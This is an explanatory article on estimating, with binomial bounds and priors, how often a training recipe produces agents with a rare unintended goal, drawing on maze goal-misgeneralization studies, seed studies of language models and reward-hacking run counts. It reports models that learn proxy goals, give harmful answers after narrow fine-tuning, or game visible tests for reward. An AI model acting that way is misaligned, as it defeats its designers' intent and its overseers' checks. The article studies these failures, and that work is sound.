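# Estimating how often a training recipe yields agents with a rare unintended goal

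## What is being estimated when the same training recipe is run many times?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number in return, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high numbers become more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train an agent to find its way through randomly generated mazes to a yellow diagonal line. The line was always yellow and nothing else in the maze gave any reward, so the goals "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" led to exactly the same reward in every maze.

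Seeking lines and seeking yellow objects lead to different behaviour once the colours change. When the researchers placed the trained agent in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials, leaving out cases where the route to the gem ran through the line). If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, it learned the wrong goal and is good at pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills outside its training environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

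An agent that breaks down is a different and often milder problem than one that skilfully pursues an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and accumulated negative reward, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Under their definition, behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well, and the agent need not represent the goal or desire to reach it.

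The goal an agent learns can depend on chance. A training recipe is everything a developer fixes about training: the environment or data, the network's architecture, the algorithm, its settings and the software. A number called the seed sets the remaining randomness. A run is one complete execution of the recipe and yields one trained agent. Langosco and colleagues reported that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds. This consistency is decent evidence that a goal is common, but almost no evidence about whether one run in a hundred would learn a different goal. A rare goal is an unintended goal that only a small minority of runs learn, and the direct way to find out how often a recipe produces one is to run the recipe many times and count.

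### Why the seed can decide the goal

A proxy goal earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made this precise by classifying training levels, such as individual mazes. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, so the level gives no training signal against the proxy goal, however often it comes up. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly at the intended goal, so training on that level can discourage the proxy goal. All the yellow-line mazes were non-distinguishing.

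Adding a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose scores in each level run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that follows the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing in 99% of levels and at most 1 point in each of the rest, so its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. Real training stops near the best possible score, and if any score within 0.01 is close enough, this agent counts as fully trained. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this argument, showing that training may accept such an agent. They deliberately did not address how likely training is to produce one.

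D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the kind used in training. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Suppose a solver for x + y = 10 starts from a random guess and moves to the nearest solution. From (0, 4) it ends at (3, 7), and from (5, 3) it ends at (6, 4), both with zero error. Neural network training also starts from a random guess, but it has far more unknowns, which are the network's weights.

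Retraining distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data push every model towards the same mistake, as when doctors' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions reveal the diagnosis. In that case, two identically trained models should show the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed scored alike on ordinary tests but diverged on tests designed to probe particular behaviours. Those models learned from data without acting in an environment. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained by reward. They rebuilt the yellow-line maze in a simpler form and found that changing the seed alone could switch an agent's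 preference from colour to shape.

In their maze, the seed set both the network's initial weights and the training levels. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) varied the initial weights and the order of the data separately in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small Transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) to judge strings of brackets. Two rules, "equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" and "properly nested brackets", gave the same answer on every training string. For each combination of settings, they paired each of five seeds for the weights with each of three for the data order. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the rules disagreed, the two seeds mattered about equally, and in the most extreme cases changing one of them moved a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.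 These models were classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents in mazes.

Two equally good solutions need not be equally likely, though. Shah and colleagues say that which one a model learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the tendency of an architecture and algorithm to favor some solutions over others, and on random effects such as the initial weights. The recipe fixes the inductive biases, which set the probability of each solution, and the seed determines which one a particular run produces.

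### From a count to a probability

The rate, p, is the probability that a fresh run yields an agent with the rare goal. If the software is fully deterministic, each seed always produces the same outcome, so the only randomness is in the choice of seed, and p is the share of possible seeds that lead to the rare goal.

This makes p a property of the recipe, and a different recipe may have a very different p. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in another set of mazes to reach objects with a particular colour and shape. Shape tended to influence their agents' choices among unfamiliar objects more than colour did, the reverse of the yellow-gem result. p also doesn't describe any existing agent, because training has already settled that agent's goal one way or the other. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification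 in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) similarly distinguishes comparing single models from comparing distributions of models.

Now suppose someone executes n runs and labels each agent as having the rare goal or not. Let K be the number of cases. Any particular sequence of outcomes with k cases in it (a case in run 12 and nowhere else, say) has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). There are C(n, k) such sequences, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Adding them up gives the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin:

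P(K = k) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

The formula needs three assumptions. Every run must have the same p, which fails if somebody fixes a bug halfway through and pools the counts from before and after. The runs must be independent, so that for a given p the outcome of one run carries no information about another. This is most obviously in doubt when all the runs start from the same half-trained network. The labels must also be correct.

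Correct labels also require agents to fall into two groups. Li and colleagues found that their models clustered around distinct rules, which supports a yes-or-no label. But 18 of the 270 models followed a third rule based on the first bracket alone, and only 53% had settled stably near one of the two main rules by the researchers' own criterion. With maze agents, researchers have to choose a cut-off. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 1,000 unseen levels and treated reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it. They chose 80% because an agent heading for one object accidentally walked over a second, invisible object about 20% of the time.

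If a recipe with a true rate of 1% is run 100 times, the chance of seeing no cases is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one case is also about 37%, the chance of two is about 18%, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. If many teams repeated this experiment, over a third would see no cases and might report a rate of zero, while about one in thirteen would report 3% or more, even if every team ran the experiment correctly. The observed share K/n is right on average, but with 100 runs and a rate this low, it is an unreliable estimate in any single experiment.

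p is easy to confuse with how often one given agent misbehaves. Imagine that 1% of the agents from recipe A misbehave in every episode (one attempt at one level) and the rest never do, while every agent from recipe B misbehaves in 1% of its episodes. Both recipes average 1% over agents and episodes. A few thousand episodes with one agent from recipe B reveal nearly everything about it, but one agent from recipe A has a 99% chance of showing no misbehaviour even after a million episodes, and only more runs can reveal the agents that do misbehave. One episode from each of 100 agents cannot distinguish the recipes, because each episode has a 1% chance of misbehaviour either way. Distinguishing them takes many agents and repeated episodes with each. Brown and Young, for example, recorded 27,600 episodes per agent (100 for each of 276 pairs of objects) but used a single seed for each agent, which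 they list as a limitation. That is plenty for describing each agent's preferences, but for estimating p, n is still 1. Counting repeated measurements of one thing as independent cases is called pseudoreplication, and *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends averaging repeats within each seed to avoid it.

### What a confidence bound promises

Because a single count can mislead, it should come with a bound. If k cases are observed, the upper bound U is the largest true rate p at which there would still be at least a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer cases. This is a one-sided 95% bound, the confidence level used from here on unless the text gives another figure. For three cases in 100 runs, U is about 7.6%, because at that true rate only one experiment in twenty would show three cases or fewer. Even when no cases are observed in n runs, U is above zero, at roughly 3/n by the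 rule of three.

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. If many teams each ran the recipe n times and computed U this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true rate, whatever that rate is. For example, if the true rate is 5% and each team does 100 runs, a team's bound falls below 5% only if the team sees zero cases or one, which happens to about 3.7% of teams. The other 96.3% get a correct bound. This is slightly above 95% because the number of cases is always a whole number and the method is conservative.

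A team that has computed U = 7.6% cannot conclude that p has a 95% probability of being below 7.6%, because that particular bound is either right or wrong. Using the count to assign probabilities to values of p requires a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible before the first run. Two people with different priors can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same 100 agents. The best guess from three cases in 100 is a rate of around 3%, while U is the highest rate at which three cases would not be a surprisingly low count.

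The 95% guarantee also depends on the assumptions behind the binomial formula. If the test for the rare goal misses half of the agents that have it, or if the 100 runs all branch off from five half-trained networks, the formula still gives a value for U, but the guarantee no longer applies.

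## What have large populations of retrained agents shown?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 maze agents and tested them in more than ten million episodes. They first reran the yellow-line experiment of Langosco and colleagues with the same code and settings, and noticed that objects were often missing from the image the agent received. The software draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels but shrinks the image to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased lines about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. An agent that went to the yellow gem had therefore often not seen the red line. The gem and the yellow line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

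They built a simpler maze to remove these differences. The new mazes were always 5 × 5 squares, instead of ranging from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25, and had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. The researchers also redrew the lines and gems in pure colours and ended each test episode when the agent reached either object. Training became about sixty times faster, which made hundreds of runs practical. The first agent they trained this way still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

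### How the study scored each agent

Each agent received two scores for each pair of test objects, both from the same 1,000 unseen levels. The preference score is the share of levels in which the agent reached a given object before the other. A score of 80% counted as a full preference, to allow for accidental steps onto the other object.

The other score, mean episode length, measures capability. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took 96. Interpreting an agent's behavior requires both scores. An agent that reaches each object first in half of the levels is competent and has no preference if it averages 4 steps, but may just be wandering if it averages 96. The mean can mislead, since an agent that solves most levels in 4 steps and gets stuck in the rest could average 200, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this.

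### One hundred agents and three test lines

The first batch had 100 agents, each trained for 10 million steps to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. The agents differed only in their random seed. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line in testing, most agents strongly preferred the gem and navigated well. Several others navigated just as well but had no preference.

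The researchers then swapped the red line for a green one and tested the same 100 agents again. Many now preferred the green line to the yellow gem, others still preferred the gem, and most agents kept their skills. This is good evidence that the seed alone can determine which goal an agent learns, because competent agents trained with the same recipe went to different objects. With a blue line, some agents could no longer navigate.

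The colour of the line may matter so much because the agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and training rewards both methods equally. Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that the agents relying on green went to the green line, while those relying on red went to the yellow gem. The background textures contain unequal amounts of the three colours, which might be why a red line and a green line gave such different results.

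They checked this by training 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for the red line against the yellow gem and for the green line against the yellow gem now looked much more alike. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference and had presumably learned to use both grids.

If this explanation is right, an agent that prefers a green line to a red line probably relies on the green grid, where a red line on a black background is invisible. It should therefore also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Across the 100 agents, a straight-line fit between these two preferences gave an R² of 0.56, so one preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the other. The relationship is fairly strong, but weaker than the researchers expected.

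Some agents don't fit this pattern. Agent-8894 (the number is its training seed) preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. If it relied on the green grid alone, it could not have seen the red line it chose over the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it learned something about shape as well as colour. Another 100 agents, trained to reach a red line on a black background, also split roughly evenly when tested with a yellow line and a red gem. Red appears in only one grid, so there should have been no arbitrary choice and no goal misgeneralization, and the researchers say they cannot explain the split.

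These agents may differ in what they can see rather than in what they pursue. This distinction doesn't matter under the behavioural definition of a goal, but it affects how widely the result applies. If much of the split comes from how computers encode colour, we can learn little from its size about systems that don't look for brightly coloured objects. The researchers also point out that real images rarely contain pure colours.

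### The 512 white-line agents

After noticing odd agents in several batches, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White combines full red, green and blue, so agents can find the line in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. This took about 5.6 million episodes in total and produced 22 scores per agent. They then searched the scores for unusual agents using clustering software, outlier-detection software and simple sorting.

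Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the designer wanted an agent that seeks lines, Agent-439 has an unintended goal. Relying on the blue grid alone would produce this behaviour, because a yellow line contains no blue and so can't be distinguished from the black background in that grid. However, the study doesn't establish how Agent-439 works.

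The other outliers vary a lot:

- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as though they ignored blue.
- Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both had a very high preference for blue lines. Agent-1278 broke down when it had to choose between a red line and a green line, and Agent-410 did not.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test. Agent-9986 had no colour preference either, but was much less capable when the lines were pure red, green or blue.
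- Agent-9510 lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines, even though a white line was what it had learned to reach.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and it strongly favoured purple lines.
- Agent-6406 seemed to have circular preferences among cyan, yellow and purple. All of these preferences were between 45% and 50%, so the researchers dismiss them as a statistical artefact.

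They also list Agent-1983, which capably pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one, even though its batch had earned reward only from red lines.

Several of these cases reflect poor capability rather than rare goals. Agent-9510 and Agent-2875 mostly got worse at navigating, while Agent-439 navigated well to an object that other capable agents did not strongly prefer. Agent-439's preference is very unlikely to be noise, because the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for an agent that reaches an object first in 80% of 1,000 levels.

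Agent-439 shows that a recipe can produce a very unusual agent through the choice of seed alone, but it is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. The researchers looked for outliers after they had the scores, and with 512 agents and 22 scores for each, every score will have some agent at its extreme. "One in 512" is therefore the frequency of a behaviour that they singled out because it was rare. Even if they had defined the behaviour in advance, a single case would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. A better estimate would come from using Agent-439's behaviour as the definition, training a new batch of agents with new seeds, and leaving Agent-439 out of the count.

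### The rare share depends on the test objects

In four of the study's tests, the agent has to choose between the colour and the shape of the object it was trained on. Each test offers a gem in the training object's colour and a line in another colour, and the tests differ in the colours they use.

| Training object and background | Agents | Choice in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, textured | 100 | Yellow gem or red line | Most strongly prefer the gem |
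| Yellow line, textured | The same 100 | Yellow gem or green line | Many prefer the line, others the gem |
| Red line, black | 100 | Red gem or yellow line | Roughly even split |
| White line, black | 512 | White gem or yellow line | One capable agent strongly prefers the gem |

The first two rows come from the same agents and differ only in the colour of one test object. Choosing the line is rare in the first row, which on its own would suggest that these agents care about colour, but it is common in the second. The last row comes from a different recipe, and there the agents that follow colour are rare.

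Defining the rate p therefore requires a test as well as a recipe. "The probability that this recipe yields a colour-seeking agent" has no definite value until someone specifies which objects the agent will choose between and what score counts as a preference. A reassuring count on one test also does not rule out a split on another. A team that used only the red line would have had little reason to suspect that its 100 agents would divide over a green one.

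### Populations of other networks

Language researchers had found a similar pattern a few years earlier. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took one copy of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and further trained it 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On new examples similar to the training examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

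The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat one sentence as following from another whenever the other contains all its words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples that swap subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so the typical model was following the shortcut.

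As in the maze, the spread depended heavily on the test. The shortcut also fails on passive sentences ("the senators were helped by the managers" does not mean that the senators helped the managers), and all 100 models scored between 0% and 4% on these. Someone who tested only passives would have concluded that the seed makes no difference.

These results are harder to turn into a rate because the models have no natural dividing line. Across all the examples that defeat the word-overlap shortcut, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, and McCoy and colleagues report this range without naming a cut-off. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) later compared the ten best models on these examples, which they call generalizing, with the ten worst, which they call heuristic. They joined the early layers of one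 model to the later layers of another. Hybrids of two models from the same group worked about as well as the originals. When the models came from different groups, joining them in roughly the last quarter of the network significantly reduced accuracy. Brown and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the two groups in separate basins, meaning regions of low training error with higher error between them.

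This suggests that the difference between the groups is real and not just an arbitrary cutoff in a continuous range. But choosing the ten best and ten worst runs set the size of each group in advance, so we can't use those sizes to estimate what share of runs ends up in each. All 100 runs also started from the same copy of BERT. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models might vary even more if someone also repeated BERT's original training, as the creators of the MultiBERTs later did.

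Researchers sometimes want the rare outcome. McCoy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liška and colleagues (2018) trained 5,000 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to apply lookup tables in combination. Most of the networks failed on new combinations, but a small number succeeded. McCoy and colleagues also recall training 100 networks of each of six architectures on data that fitted two different rules. Some architectures favored the same rule in every run, while with others, some runs strongly favored one rule and some the other. Whether the seed affected which rule a network favored therefore depended on the architecture, which is part of the recipe.

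*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) studied world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment behaves. The environment had a hidden parameter that a model could work out from how things changed over time. After training, a linear readout tested whether the model had picked up this parameter. The experiment set the pass mark, an R² of 0.03, in advance, which avoids the problem of defining the outcome after looking at the results.

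After a few early runs gave mixed results, Vakalis fixed the design, discarded those runs and trained twenty new models. Nine passed. The two-sided 95% interval for the rate is wide, from 23% to 68%, but she had defined what she was measuring before she counted. She had also predicted that no model would score within a specified band around the pass mark, and none did. This makes the yes-or-no label more convincing, since a slightly different pass mark would have given the same count.

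The number of models that passed also depended on how long they were trained. None of the same twenty models had passed after 4,000 steps, and nine had after 16,000. A rate measured early in training may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate among finished agents. Vakalis measured what the models represent, not what goals they pursue, so nine in twenty is not a rate of goal misgeneralization. The result does show that runs of one fixed recipe can split almost evenly between two outcomes.

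### Counting misaligned and reward-hacking runs

Emergent misalignment in large language models is closer to goal misgeneralization. A model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with two seeds each. For each model and seed, they trained one version on insecure code and another on secure code. Both versions completed 240 neutral prompts three times each, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a run as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the other.

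Two of the 12 models were misaligned on both seeds, three on only one seed, and the other seven on neither. The three mixed results suggest that the seed determined the outcome, but the evidence is weaker than in the maze because a run's label depends partly on how noisy its scores are. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was not labeled misaligned on one seed despite a gap of 1.34 points, whereas Qwen3-235B was labeled misaligned with a gap of only 1.02. A model can therefore get different labels on two seeds without behaving very differently.

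Two seeds are also too few to estimate a rate well. If a model is clean on both, its true rate of misaligned runs could still be as high as 78%, because at that rate two clean runs would happen about 5% of the time. The models in this study go up to 671 billion parameters, far larger than any maze agent, but Schreiber and Goldstein repeated only the short final stage of training, so their counts can't be used to estimate how often the full recipe for a large model would produce a misaligned one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that outliers like theirs may exist among large models, but they have no count to support this.

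The percentages usually quoted for emergent misalignment measure a different quantity, the share of a model's answers that are misaligned. They also vary with the test. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study found 20% on eight questions that its authors had picked for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed beforehand. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the figures also depend on the judge model and the thresholds researchers set, and that models with similar overall figures can misbehave in very different ways.

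Some studies of reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, report more seeds. *hacktrace* (2026) lists the outcomes of twenty runs that trained models to write code, ten at each of two values of a setting called λ. A run counted as hacking when the model did far better on the tests it could see than on the full set. With λ at 0, seven runs ended in hacking, two collapsed (the model passed no tests) and one stayed honest. With λ at 10, two ended in hacking, one collapsed and seven stayed honest.

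A list like this shows how much the runs differ, which an average would hide. With λ at 10, one run had a gap of 0.85 between visible tests and all tests, and most had gaps below 0.2. The average gap of about 0.22 could be mistaken for mild hacking in every run. The list also shows how much the count depends on the cut-off. A run with a gap of 0.33 counted as hacking and one with a gap of 0.25 counted as honest, so a slightly lower cut-off would have put three runs in ten in the hacking group. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot only the average reward across seeds in their mazes, where a middling value could mean either that every agent was mediocre or that half of them had learned the proxy goal.

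Ten seeds is a lot for this literature. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), another study of reward hacking, plots results for each seed and caps one experiment at ten seeds per condition, dropping extra runs regardless of their results. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses three seeds for each of two training objectives. Under one objective, the measured effect was positive for two seeds and negative for the third, although it was statistically significant in each run alone.

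Using only a few seeds is more defensible when the aim is to estimate an average. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, includes 20 seeds per task to check how many are enough. The typical margin of error on the average score fell from about 90% of the average with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and seeds beyond the fifth added little on most tasks. On two tasks, however, the first three runs happened to have similar scores, and the next 17 had quite different ones. Stopping at five seeds would be a bad rule for a rare goal. If 1% of runs learn the goal, there is a 95% chance that none of five runs will learn it, and an 82% chance that none of 20 will.

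## What does seeing zero or one case in n runs say about the true rate?

Suppose a team runs a recipe n times and none of the agents has the rare goal. If the true rate is p, each agent has probability 1 − p of lacking the goal, so the probability that all n agents lack it is (1 − p)^n if the runs are independent. For 100 runs, this is 37% at a true rate of 1%, 13% at 2% and 0.6% at 5%. Zero cases in 100 runs is therefore unsurprising if the true rate is 1% or 2%, but it is strong evidence against a rate of 5%.

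The upper bound U is the rate at which n clean runs would have exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact bound:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking the natural logarithm of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05, which is about −3 (−2.996). When U is small, ln(1 − U) is very close to −U, so nU ≈ 3 and U ≈ 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it needs no calculator. The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. At 99% it would be −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

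| Runs, all clean | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 512 | 0.583% | 0.586% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The rule of three always gives a bound that is too high, but the difference hardly matters from about 30 runs upwards. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the exact formula to check software that flags AI-written text. It reports that a sample with no cases must have a size of at least 2,995 for the bound to fall below 0.1%, while the rule of three suggests 3,000. With ten runs, the rule gives 30% instead of 26%, and with one run it gives an impossible 300%.

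In *Comments by Browne and Eddings and Reply* (2002), a set of letters to a statistics journal, Browne proposed using 3/(n + 1.7) as the upper bound for small samples. For three or more runs, this is within about 1% of the exact bound. But Robert Winkler pointed out in his reply that Browne's letter has 0.95 where the exact formula should have 0.05. After ten runs with no cases, the misprinted formula gives an upper bound of 0.5% instead of 26%.

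Many studies stop at three or five seeds, and five clean ones are compatible with a goal that 45% of runs learn.

### Where the rule came from

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for monitoring drug safety, traces the first discussion of this rule in the medical literature to 1975 and describes the rule's origin as unknown. The usual reference is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident.

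*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits the example of a dye that radiologists had used for years, which caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye had caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old dye's known risk. If the new dye were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record is almost no evidence that the new dye is safer.

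Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues considered it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such study.

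They also warned that a higher bound from a smaller series does not mean a higher risk. A recipe with no cases in five runs has a bound of 45%, and one with no cases in 500 has a bound of 0.6%, but the first may well be safer. Drug regulators have run into this problem. According to the review of drug safety methods, official guidance recommends using the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors reported only after a drug went on sale. This treats an upper bound as an estimate, which can make some side effects look more common than they are.

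Adding bounds causes a similar problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine risks calculated with the rule of three. Suppose 100 runs show neither of two rare goals. Each goal has an upper bound of 3%, and adding the two gives 6%. But because none of the 100 runs shows either goal, the bound on the rate of "either goal" is also 3%. It is better to define the combined outcome and count it directly.

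Developers rarely publish the counts needed for these calculations. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models (existing models trained further for a particular task) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only three models had documentation that included results from more than one training run, and none had documentation that included a failure rate. Choi and colleagues propose that developers publish the number of runs, the number that failed and an upper bound on the failure rate. In their study, a failure is a low score on a task rather than an unintended goal, but the same mathematics applies.

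### One case or more

Once a case turns up, the standard way to calculate a confidence interval for the true rate is the method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It uses the binomial distribution directly, and *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) notes that this guarantees an interval that contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level.

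The upper bound after k cases is the rate at which k or fewer cases would have a 5% chance. With one case, this means adding the probability of no cases to the probability of exactly one:

(1 − U)^n + nU(1 − U)^(n−1) = 0.05

U has no simple formula here, but *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) expresses such bounds as percentiles of the beta distribution, which ordinary spreadsheets can calculate. U is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. When n is large and k is small, U is about 4.7/n after one case, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. Finding one case in 100 runs instead of none therefore raises U from 3.0% to 4.7%.

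A lower bound is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing k or more cases. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. One-sided bounds and two-sided intervals are easy to confuse because much statistical software reports two-sided intervals by default. After 100 clean runs, it will show an upper limit of 3.6%, whereas the one-sided bound is 3.0%.

The maze experiments contain a good example. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe outliers among their agents as occurring "on a scale of 1 in 500". Agent-439, which capably sought the white gem, was the only one of its kind among 512, so the observed share is 1/512, or about 0.2%. The lower end of the two-sided interval is the rate at which 512 runs would have a 2.5% chance of producing any such agent:

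1 − (1 − p)^512 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975^(1/512) ≈ 0.0049%

The upper end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of producing at most one:

(1 − p)^512 + 512p(1 − p)^511 = 0.025, so p ≈ 1.08%

The true rate behind "1 in 500" could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92. If it is 1 in 20,000, the researchers were lucky to find Agent-439, and a second batch of 512 would almost certainly contain no agent like it. If it is 1 in 92, they should have expected five or six such agents, and a second batch would almost certainly contain at least one. Even this wide interval assumes that they had defined the behaviour in advance.

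### Why the usual interval fails

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, the observed share s plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). This normal approximation treats the count as following a symmetrical bell curve, which works well for a coin that lands heads about half the time.

If no runs produce the goal, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, wrongly implying that the recipe can never produce the goal. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the usual approximations don't work for medical studies with no adverse events, and that such studies often report no interval at all.

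The normal approximation is not much better with one case. For 1 in 512, it gives an interval from −0.19% to 0.58%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is only about half the exact figure of 1.08%. That upper end is even below 0.72%, the exact two-sided upper limit after 512 runs with no cases.

Larger samples don't solve this if the goal is correspondingly rarer. When the true rate is 1/n, about 37% of experiments with n runs find no cases, and the normal approximation then gives an interval from 0 to 0, which misses the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate at most about 63% of the time, whether n is 500 or 5 million. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) gives a similar warning about using this approximation for rare failures in engineering.

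The Wilson interval is a better approximation. It calculates a separate standard error for each candidate rate, so the standard error doesn't vanish when the observed share is zero. After n clean runs, its two-sided upper limit is about 3.84/(n + 3.84). *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that this limit resembles the rule of three. For 100 clean runs it is 3.7%, close to the exact two-sided limit of 3.6%.

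The exact method is often more cautious than it needs to be. With 512 runs, the lowest possible one-sided 95% bound is 0.583%, which is the bound after seeing no cases. If a goal is rarer than that, the bound will be above the true rate in every experiment, not just in 95% of them. But the team can't tell from 512 clean runs whether the rate is 1 in 200 or 1 in a million.

### Adding a prior

Calculating the probability that the true rate lies below some value requires a prior. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density at each rate p is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). Winkler and colleagues suggest reading it as the information from a + b earlier trials, a of which were cases, though a and b don't have to be whole numbers.

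After k cases in n runs, the Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), which is called the posterior. If all n runs are clean, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n), so only the second number changes.

Statisticians often use one of two priors when they want to assume very little. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives equal weight to every rate from 0% to 100%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Someone who expected a rate of around 1% might instead choose Beta(1, 99). The table shows how these three priors change after 30 clean runs. There is a 95% probability that the rate is below the "95% limit".

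| Prior | 95% limit before any runs | Mean rate after 30 clean runs | 95% limit after 30 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 99.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 3.0% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

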